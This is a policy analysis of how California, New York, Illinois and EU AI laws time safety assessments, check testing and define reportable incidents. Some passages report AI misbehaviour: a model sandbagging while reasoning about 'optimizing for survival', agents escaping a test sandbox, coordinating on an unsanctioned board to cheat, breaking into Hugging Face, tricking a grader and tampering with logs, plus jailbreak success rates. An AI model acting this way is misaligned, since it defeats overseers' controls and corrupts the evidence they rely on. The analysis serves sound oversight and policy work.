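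In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued for acting earlier than release. A powerful model can do harm before it has any customers, because an employee can misuse it or an AI agent can sabotage the company's research. Cars and toys, by contrast, mainly endanger the people who buy them, so testing just before sale suits them. At a minimum, METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. SB 1047 would similarly have required developers to assess a covered model before using it for much beyond training and evaluation.

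This trigger also changes what testers look for. Unlike customers, an internal agent can often reach a company's training code, so testers need to check whether it can tamper with experiments as well as whether it can escape control.

First use, however, is hard to date. Charnock and colleagues point out that internal systems change continuously through training and redeployment, so there is probably no natural moment to report on them. A researcher who asks an unfinished checkpoint to fix a bug has already used it internally, and few drafters would want to require a full assessment before that.

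### The triggers in the enacted laws

| Law | At release | After a change | For internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" | Same deadline for "a substantially modified version" | Summaries "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" |
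| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU AI Act and Code | Before "placing on the market" | Before releasing a change that materially undermines the last safety justification | No separate report |

METR describes the release trigger the same way for all three states and lists Illinois's reporting duties as largely matching California's. Illinois does not require a framework until a year after its act takes effect, so a transparency report there in 2027 may summarise assessments made under a framework that only other states require.

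The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a limited release counts, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. That exception lets outside testers use the model before the report is ready, but a company could also stretch it to cover a long trial with paying customers. A drafter could prevent this by limiting the number of outside users or the length of the trial.

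"Placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU. A company can therefore launch a model in the United States and owe the AI Office a report on it only when the company brings the model to Europe. Delaney and colleagues think the EU covers internal use less clearly than the states do. The AI Act requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development, but doesn't specify whether development includes a company's own use of the model.

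SB 53 also covers internal use by requiring a developer's framework to describe how it reviews assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The legislature did not define "extensively". A company could reasonably apply the word to a model that 2,000 engineers use every day. It could also argue that a model running experiments for a team of 20 is not used extensively, although the smaller team may give its model far more access.

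### Testing against a launch date

One advantage of a release trigger is that the launch date is public, so anyone can check whether a report came with the launch. Testers can also examine the product with its final safeguards, and the company has a strong reason to finish the paperwork.

The same commercial pressure pushes testing into the last few weeks before release. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude to collect developers' and evaluators' disclosures of how long evaluators had access to models before release, and spot-checked the results. METR had an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take a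 significant amount of time. The longest recent access period was for GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before launch. Companies often don't disclose these periods, so the examples may not be typical.

An evaluator can run automated question sets and some red teaming in a week, but that is hardly enough time for an uplift study. None of the state laws sets a minimum testing period, although some 2026 proposals would add a waiting period. The EU's Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days.

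A release trigger also never applies to a model that the company keeps to itself. Arnold and Llerena note that one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because selling them would help competitors. If they are right, companies will increasingly not have to produce transparency reports for their most capable models.

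### Updates that add up

SB 53 lets each company define "substantially modified", but the company's framework must describe how it decides that a change is large enough to need a new report. The legislature left the definition open because developers change their models constantly, and a report for every bug fix would waste time. However, the wording also gives companies an incentive to split one large improvement into several small ones.

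Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of long, unsupervised tasks when it goes on sale, and four updates raise the score to 46, 53, 61 and 68. The company's framework treats a rise of 10 points as substantial. If the company compares each version with the one before, the gains are 6, 7, 8 and 7 points, so no update needs a report, even though the model has gained 28 points since anyone assessed it.

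If the company instead compares each version with the last one it assessed, the second update is 13 points above the launch version and needs a report. The fourth is 15 points above the second and needs another. A drafter could require this comparison by adding "since the most recent assessment" after "substantially modified". The company would still choose the test and the number of points, but it could no longer avoid reports by releasing improvements in small steps.

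To apply either rule, a company has to run some test on every update. These tests can be cheap and automated, but they have to measure the dangerous ability itself, because a model may get better at hacking while its general score barely moves. New tools can also make a model better at hacking without further training, and a company that counts only changes to the weights as updates would miss this.

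### Reporting by the calendar

Under a fixed schedule, a company reports every few months, whether or not it has released anything. Arnold and Llerena report METR's argument that periodic reporting saves time and avoids the incentive to rush assessments before a launch. A tester who finds something odd a week before a quarterly deadline can investigate it without delaying a product. A schedule also covers models that never reach customers, and a regulator can easily notice a missing report.

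The main objection is cost. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that difficult tests of AI agents take a lot of computing and are hard to run reliably. They expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process, but they did not estimate the amount. Anthropic's experience suggests that frequent testing can also make the tests worse. Its voluntary 2023 policy called for evaluations at least every three months, but the company changed this to six months in 2024, explaining that the shorter cycle had led teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness and better methods.

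Developers could, however, report quarterly without running a new uplift study each quarter. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer reuse recent studies that remain valid, and largely reaffirm its last report if little has changed. This answers much of the cost objection, though someone would still have to check for changes.

A fixed interval can also miss a sudden jump in ability. If a company submits a summary on 30 June and the next day gives its internal model new training that doubles its hacking score, the next summary isn't due until 30 September, 91 days later. A model could even enter internal use and be released between two reports. For example, a model that staff began using on 1 April and the company released on 13 May would be public before the 30 June summary.

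Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Delaney and colleagues base their version on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A developer would have 14 days to update the argument if a change undermined it, and quarterly reports would catch small changes that had added up. In the example above, the regulator would hear about the new training by 15 July. Both proposals rely on the company to notice the change and admit that it matters. Combining the two triggers is better than using either alone because the quarterly date limits how long the company can delay that admission.

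California's phrase "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" weakens that limit. The company sets the schedule and informs the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing. SB 53 does not define "reasonable" or expressly allow the office to reject a schedule. A company could propose six months, citing the EU's interval. A yearly schedule would be harder to defend for models that change every few weeks.

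### One developer's year

In this example, a large frontier developer has signed the EU's Code. On 18 January 2027 it starts using a new model throughout the company but never releases it. On 3 May it releases a second, less capable model in California and the EU, then updates that model on 14 June, 16 August, 18 October and 13 December. The released model has the scores from the earlier example.

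| Date in 2027 | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January: internal model enters wide use | Review under the company's framework | No model report |
| End of each quarter | Confidential summary of internal-use assessments | Nothing due |
| 5 to 30 April | Nothing due | Twenty business days of access for outside evaluators |
| 3 May: release | Transparency report | Model report |
| June to December: four updates | Report if "substantially modified" | New report if the change materially undermines the last one |
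| By 3 November | Nothing due | Updated model report and second outside evaluation |

California law requires at least five documents, one transparency report for the release and four summaries for the internal model. The company's rule for updates determines how many more are due.

| Company's rule for updates | Transparency reports | Internal-use summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous version | 1 | 4 | 5 |
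| Compare with the last assessed version | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Treat every update as substantial | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The company may have done much less testing than these document counts suggest, because SB 53 does not require a new assessment for each quarterly summary. A company that compares each update with the previous version could produce all five documents from two rounds of testing, one on the internal model in January and one on the public model before its release. On a six-month schedule, it would have to produce only three documents.

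Under the Code, a signatory should bring in outside evaluators for a new model and then at least every six months for its most capable models, which means two outside evaluations in this example. To give the evaluators twenty business days each time, the company must grant them access by 5 April for the first evaluation and by 6 October, ignoring public holidays, for the second. A signatory should also update its model report every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. This company must therefore produce at least two model reports, however it labels its updates. If it judged that the August and December updates had materially undermined its earlier justification, it would have to finish a new assessment before releasing each update and produce three reports in all.

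The second evaluation would cover the October version, which scores 61, even if the company's Californian framework treated none of the updates as substantial. However, METR notes that a signatory need not engage outside evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

California gets up to four summaries on the internal model and may get only one report on the public one. The EU gets at least two reports on the public model and none devoted to the internal one, which is more capable. A drafter who wanted both models tested during the year could combine California's quarterly summaries with the Code's six-monthly evaluation.

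### Reports on internal use since January 2026

Companies send their internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The final amendments to SB 53 removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Under the enacted text, the office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Outsiders therefore can't see how many summaries companies have filed or which tests the summaries describe.

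Anthropic has published the most on the subject. It issued general risk reports in February and August 2026, and a report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging the company's work. METR reviewed sections of both general reports, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and on AI that automates research. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

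METR has meanwhile started trying out the regular assessments it prefers. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to work with companies on periodic assessments of the risk of losing control of frontier systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part voluntarily in the first exercise, giving METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates that exercise to February and March 2026 and a second to August through October.

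SB 53 should not get credit for these publications. Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk in the summer of 2025, before the governor signed the law, and Delaney and colleagues treat Anthropic's later reports as industry practice that goes beyond the legal minimum. Anthropic cites SB 53 in its compliance framework, but a citation in a public risk report would be weak evidence of the law's influence, because the statute doesn't require a public report on internal use.

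Secrecy also limits what officials can do with the summaries. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict sharing internal-use assessments, even though national security is mainly a federal responsibility and these assessments may contain the information most relevant to it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers base public reports on their confidential summaries, with the sensitive parts redacted. A legislature could require such reports and allow a delay of a few months so that they don't reveal an upcoming product.

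## Saying who designs the tests and who checks them

Once a law has set a deadline for an assessment, someone has to choose the tests and someone has to check that the developer ran them. California lets each developer design its own testing and then requires it to follow what it wrote. The EU's Code of Practice also leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer, but sets standards for how the testing is done, such as how much access and time the testers get. Illinois will add an auditor to check that the developer followed its procedure. None of these laws has the state write the tests, as regulators do for car exhaust.

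### Promises that companies write themselves

According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for a developer's framework or transparency reports, so the legal duty to run any particular test comes from the developer's own framework.

When a developer writes its own framework, it can improve its testing methods without waiting for a legislature, which is useful because tests in this field go out of date within months. But the developer also has a reason to promise little, because a court decides whether it broke the framework by comparing what it did with what it wrote.

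Suppose one developer writes that before each release, 60 volunteers with the model and 60 without it will attempt a task, and an outside firm will mark the results. Another writes that it will carry out "appropriate evaluations in light of expected capabilities". If both run the same trial before five releases and cancel it before the sixth because the launch date has moved forward, only the developer that gave details has clearly broken the law.

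If each of six yearly releases carries a 10 per cent chance of a cancelled trial, the chance of at least one violation in a year is:

1 − 0.9^6 = 0.47

The developer with the detailed framework has a nearly even chance of breaking the law each year, while the other has almost no chance, even though both do the same amount of testing. SB 53's fines would hardly trouble either company, but a lawsuit by the state might. A lawyer who reviews the framework before publication therefore has good reason to take the numbers out.

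Detail also helps outsiders catch a company that breaks its commitments. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives an example from August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. By her account, xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on these commitments, but nobody could have made the accusation if xAI had promised only "acceptable honesty".

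A framework that is too vague to describe what the statute lists is illegal, and the Attorney General can sue over it. But the statute sets no standard for the description, so a suit would probably succeed only if the description had very little detail. According to METR, New York will require more detailed frameworks than California does, which should make evasive wording somewhat riskier.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

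In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level at which a model could remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached that level, but took the precaution because the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

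The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No court is known to have ruled on the accusation.

The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has separate columns for the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI will apply. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's wishes, before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. According to the risk column, such a model could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions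 without human direction.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading is possible, because if the danger arises only when a model has both abilities, a safeguard against it is of little use when one is missing. But the entry in the safeguards column has its own condition, large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy. Another table in the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model could not do severe harm. The framework therefore already provided for the company's argument, in a safeguards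 report that its Safety Advisory Group would review. On OpenAI's reading, the same argument means the company does not have to prepare that report, where it would have had to support the argument.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The system card says that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

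*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, read the row much as the Midas Project later did, but with a "probably". The Midas Project has the better reading of the table. But OpenAI wrote the table five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and to decide the case a court would have to work out how two of the table's columns fit together.

A legislature could make such cases easier by specifying how to read unclear promises. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a statute could apply the same rule to frameworks. The statute could also limit any clarification to later releases, since OpenAI published its clarification in the system card for the model in dispute.

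However, a strict rule could discourage caution. OpenAI classified the model as High without being sure that it was. If a precautionary classification brings binding duties, a developer in doubt has a reason to decide that its model falls just short of High. A drafter could reduce that temptation by giving developers a short grace period to add the extra safeguards after a precautionary classification.

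### Why commitments have weakened

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes these as promises to pause development if a company approached certain red lines. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

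Competition is a likelier main cause of the companies' retreat from their promises than SB 53, even though they retreated around the time the promises became enforceable. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In July 2024, before any state had made such policies binding, two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted that companies would discard them once they became inconvenient.

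Some of the loosening also came before the law. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies gradually dropped their bans on military uses, which SB 53 does not regulate. Some early promises may also have been bad ones, written before anyone knew how to measure the abilities they referred to.

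The law has more plausibly affected which documents companies put their promises in. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU's Code (OpenAI, 2026). It also kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also keeps its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. Gallagher calls the compliance framework much thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels, although it covers more kinds of threat.

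A company with two documents can make precise promises in the voluntary one and use cautious wording in the one it can be fined for breaking. SB 53 limits this by prohibiting false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. A drafter could go further and require the legal framework to include every testing commitment the company has published elsewhere, though some companies would probably respond by publishing fewer commitments.

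### Conditions for good testing

Companies that sign the EU's Code also write and follow their own frameworks, but the Code adds conditions for the testing. According to METR's summary, evaluators should have adequate access to the model, information about it, time, computing power and staff. Access may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version that refuses few or no requests. Independent evaluators should get the same resources as the developer's team.

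Each condition guards against a way a test can be falsely reassuring. GPT-5.2 Thinking seemed to do worse than related models on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, but OpenAI found that it had refused or deflected 30 per cent of them, compared with 0.1 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outside tester with only the public version would find it hard to tell whether a model was refusing to answer or was unable to.

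Computing power matters because models often succeed only after long attempts. Irregular let GPT-5.3-Codex take up to 1,000 turns on each challenge and made it continue when it gave up. The US government testers found new results after the model had processed 50 million tokens. A tester with a small computing budget would have stopped long before that and underestimated the model's abilities.

Evaluators' skill can matter more than how long they work. OpenAI's contractors spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards on many requests, and found six that worked completely. The UK's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. That jailbreak obtained forbidden answers to about 78 per cent of a set of test requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

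Some of the Code's conditions use words such as "adequate" and "as appropriate", which leave room for argument. The Code also lets a developer withhold some access on security grounds. Even good access will not help if the developer and its evaluators choose the wrong tests.

Good testing conditions also do not determine what a company must do with the results. At least four outside organisations examined GPT-5.3-Codex before or around its release: Irregular, Apollo Research and the American and British government institutes. Their tests could inform the argument about autonomy, but none of the organisations was responsible for deciding whether OpenAI's framework required more safeguards.

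### What an Illinois auditor checks

The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

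The auditor then reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material departures and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section sets no limit on a model's risk, and Illinois has no standard for a safe model that an auditor could apply. The audit report therefore need not include an opinion on the model's danger. The act also gives the auditor a right to materials but no express right to run the model.

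Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model's hacking ability on ten simulated networks before release, and to add safeguards if the model takes over five or more. The auditor would look for records showing that staff ran the test on all ten networks, counted the successes correctly and added the safeguards if necessary. If the model took over four, the developer has complied without adding any. The auditor does not have to ask whether ten networks were enough or whether a model that takes over four is safe to release.

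The same section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who reads the act literally must check for those too. The auditor would have to compare a system card with the underlying test results, and perhaps ask whether "we found no evidence of danger" describes them fairly. But the audit is narrower than law firms have suggested. Latham & Watkins describe it as covering the act's requirements, and Levi and colleagues describe it in similar terms, but it doesn't cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in a different section.

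An auditor could have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI wrote that it had only "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous. An auditor could have checked internal records, which the public can't see, for whether staff had understood before the release that the safeguards depended on autonomy. But the auditor would have answered that months after the release, and would still have had to choose between the two readings.

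Gallagher objects that an audit adds little if the standards are weak, and predicts that Anthropic would pass one because its legal framework is easy to satisfy. Audits may even make frameworks vaguer, since a precise promise is riskier for a company when someone checks it every year. But they also make it harder for a company to quietly skip a test it promised to run.

Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of auditors at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and many AI researchers have no experience of formal audits. People who have both may already have worked for the companies they would audit. The act also lets the developer choose its auditor and switch to another the following year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even though the fee is fixed.

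### When the test is fixed in advance

If the state sets the test, it specifies the task, the equipment, the scoring and the pass mark. Every company then faces the same test and gains nothing by making a vague promise. The car industry has long faced such tests, and two cases show how manufacturers can pass one without solving the problem it was meant to address.

American regulators measured exhaust from new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. In 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, by Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University, also reported emissions from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The two Volkswagens emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory, well under the limit of 0.043, but on the road one exceeded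 the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads.

In September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched on the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them afterwards. Volkswagen had sold nearly half a million cars with this software in the United States.

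In the other case, nobody broke a rule. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced a small-overlap crash test, in which the outer quarter of a car's front on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The law does not require this test, but the institute publishes the ratings and buyers consider them, so manufacturers strengthened their cars.

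In 2016 the institute crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had earned its top rating, "good", on the driver's side, but only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned it on the passenger's side. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated "poor". The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into its passenger side than its driver's side. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it rated earned a "good".

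The driver-side test still did some good, because drivers got stronger cars, but it gave manufacturers no credit for protecting the front passenger. In both cases, researchers found the problem by running a test that the manufacturers had not prepared for.

An AI developer could likewise train a model to refuse the questions on an official test while still answering similar ones. A model may also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about biology or chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a misleading test result requires deliberate work by engineers, as it did at Volkswagen.

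The choice of test can also determine whether a model passes. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios on OpenAI's simulated networks but none of the challenges in Irregular's multi-stage set. A legislature that had picked Irregular's set would have cleared a model that would have been classed as a capable attacker under OpenAI's scenarios.

Tests also become less useful over time and need revising. OpenAI introduced its simulated networks in April 2025, rebuilt another hacking test that July to remove trivial tasks, and expanded the networks in August, November and the following February. During the February tests, GPT-5.3-Codex found a password in a logging system that the designers had accidentally left exposed, and solved one scenario without using the skill it was meant to measure. OpenAI fixed the flaw and reran the scenario. If a statute had specified the scenario, fixing it would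 have required an amendment.

A drafter can avoid some of these problems by giving the task to a technical body that can replace the tests and keep some of them secret. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a similar body in July 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes it as an independent organisation, funded by the industry and modelled partly on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. It would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing might be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. Because the companies would pay for the organisation, the statute would have to protect its power to run tests they did not expect.

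### One duty in four forms

The following clauses all deal with the same danger, a model that can break into a defended company network without human help.

| Design | Wording |
|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | "A developer shall publish and follow a framework describing how it tests for this ability." |
| Conditions for testing | "Before release, independent evaluators shall test for this ability. They shall have a version of the model without refusals, all earlier results, enough computing to run it at its highest setting, and 20 business days." |
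| Audit | The framework clause, and: "Each year an independent auditor shall report whether the developer ran the tests in its framework and described the results accurately." |
| State test | "Before release, a developer shall run the model 20 times on the state's reference network. It shall not release a model that takes over the network more than twice." |

A hypothetical developer is six weeks from a launch. Its staff have ten practice networks with few defences, and the model has taken over seven of them. It would succeed about 15 per cent of the time on a well-defended network like the state's, but nobody at the company knows that yet.

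When the developer writes its own framework, it builds it around the practice networks it already runs. It promises to test on "a range of simulated networks" and sets no pass mark. It reports the seven successes, adds that the networks had few defences, and launches on time. It has no legal reason to build a harder network, and a worse result would only complicate the launch.

Twenty business days take up four of the six weeks, so the developer has to find evaluators and give them access almost immediately. The evaluators test the model on their own well-defended network, and it takes over the network in 6 of 40 runs. The developer can still launch because the clause sets no pass mark, but it now knows about the danger and would find it hard to claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. The easiest way for a developer to avoid such a result is to hire evaluators known for gentle testing.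 A drafter could prevent this by letting the regulator choose the evaluators.

If the statute requires an audit, the developer runs the same ten networks as it would under its own framework, but its staff now keep dated records of every run and decision. If a manager cancels three runs to save time, the auditor will probably notice the following year. The company's lawyers expect this, so before the framework is published, they make sure it doesn't promise a specific number of networks.

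**A state test.** The developer builds a copy of the reference network and practises on it. It may stop using some of its other networks, because they no longer affect whether it can launch. For a model with a 15 per cent chance of success on each run, the chance of no more than two successes in 20 is:

0.85^20 + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85^19 + 190 × 0.15^2 × 0.85^18 = 0.40

The model therefore has a 40 per cent chance of passing. The clause does not forbid a second attempt, so the developer can make a trivial change and try again. With three attempts, the model's chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78 per cent. OpenAI counts a scenario as solved if a model succeeds at least once in 16 runs, and by that rule the same model would have a 93 per cent chance of showing the ability. A drafter who wants a fixed test has to decide what the task is, how to score it and whether retries count.

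The clause on testing conditions comes closest to exposing the danger in this example, but it lets the developer decide what the result means after seeing it. A drafter could add: "Before testing begins, the developer shall publish the result at which it will apply further safeguards." OpenAI's framework already sets such levels, called indicative thresholds, for its automated tests. An auditor could check a published number without interpreting a phrase such as "in conjunction with", and the legislature would not have to choose the number. A company could still set the number too high, but anyone could compare it with its rivals' numbers.

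## Defining the incidents that must be reported

A model can pass every test in its developer's framework and still behave unexpectedly, either in use or during a later test. The three state laws therefore require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state agency. The definition of that term determines which unexpected behaviors officials learn about. It also affects what developers watch for, because they can report only what they notice.

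### Four kinds of incident

The three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. The table follows AGORA's copy of California's text.

| Kind of incident | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or copying or changing them | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
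| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but other conditions apply |

The harm requirements have some odd results. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and wipes a hospital chain's billing records, which costs the chain $900 million. The developer does not have to report this as a loss of control, because nobody was hurt, or as a catastrophe, because the damage is too small. If the agent had instead broken a warehouse worker's finger with a robot arm, the developer would have had to report it.

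The theft of model weights seldom causes injury right away. Under a definition that requires injury, if someone steals a model in March and it is used to poison people in September, the theft becomes reportable only in September, and only if the developer learns of the connection. By then the state has lost six months in which it could have warned others. A report of a catastrophe also comes too late to prevent it, although it could tell officials that a model was involved.

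Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. To be reportable, it must meet four conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, so lying to a customer does not count. It must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". If a company's lawyer thought each condition was 70 per cent likely to apply, independently of the others, the chance that all four applied would be 0.7^4, or 24 per cent.

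### Deadlines in the states and the EU

| Law | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
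| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU's categories cover much smaller harms than the American ones. A company that signs the Code must report stolen weights even if nobody is injured, and serious property damage even when it is far below $1 billion. But none of the EU's four categories expressly covers a model that deceives its developer without causing harm.

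California's reporting period begins when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". When a model behaves deceptively, the developer could argue that it has discovered only a strange event until it concludes that the event shows increased catastrophic risk. A drafter can close this gap by starting the period when the developer has reason to believe that an incident may have occurred.

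The contents of a report matter as much as its deadline. According to the codified text at Counsel Stack, California's reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. The EU's Code asks for a root-cause analysis, the chain of events and any corrective measures. It also asks for updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. A developer can fill in California's form from memory, but to explain a root cause it needs detailed records of what its model did, which it must start keeping before an incident occurs.

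### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and placed the agents in an isolated environment. Agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack.

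The breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so OpenAI had to report it only if it met all four conditions for deception.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The investigators' report in late August made the case for deception much stronger. Greenblatt describes agents trying to trick the program that scored their work and to tamper with the logs of their actions.

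The agents defeated a control when they left the isolated environment, but the statute's definition also requires that they used deception to subvert a control or monitoring. OpenAI could argue that they escaped by technical means and lied only to get a better score, and that a scoring program is neither a control nor monitoring. That argument does not cover the attempts to tamper with logs, which a developer uses to monitor its agents.

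Commentators disagree most clearly about the exception for evaluations. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena reply that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and a hacking test is not designed to elicit that, even if a model cheats on it. KQED's reading would be right if the law exempted everything that happens during an evaluation.

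Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the breach did limited damage, far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. One of the investigators took a graver view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot". The statute also gives no baseline for "increased". If a developer had already concluded that its model could attack companies unaided, it could argue that the breach showed nothing new. That would be harder for a developer that had never assessed the danger, so on this reading careful assessment beforehand reduces what a company has to report.

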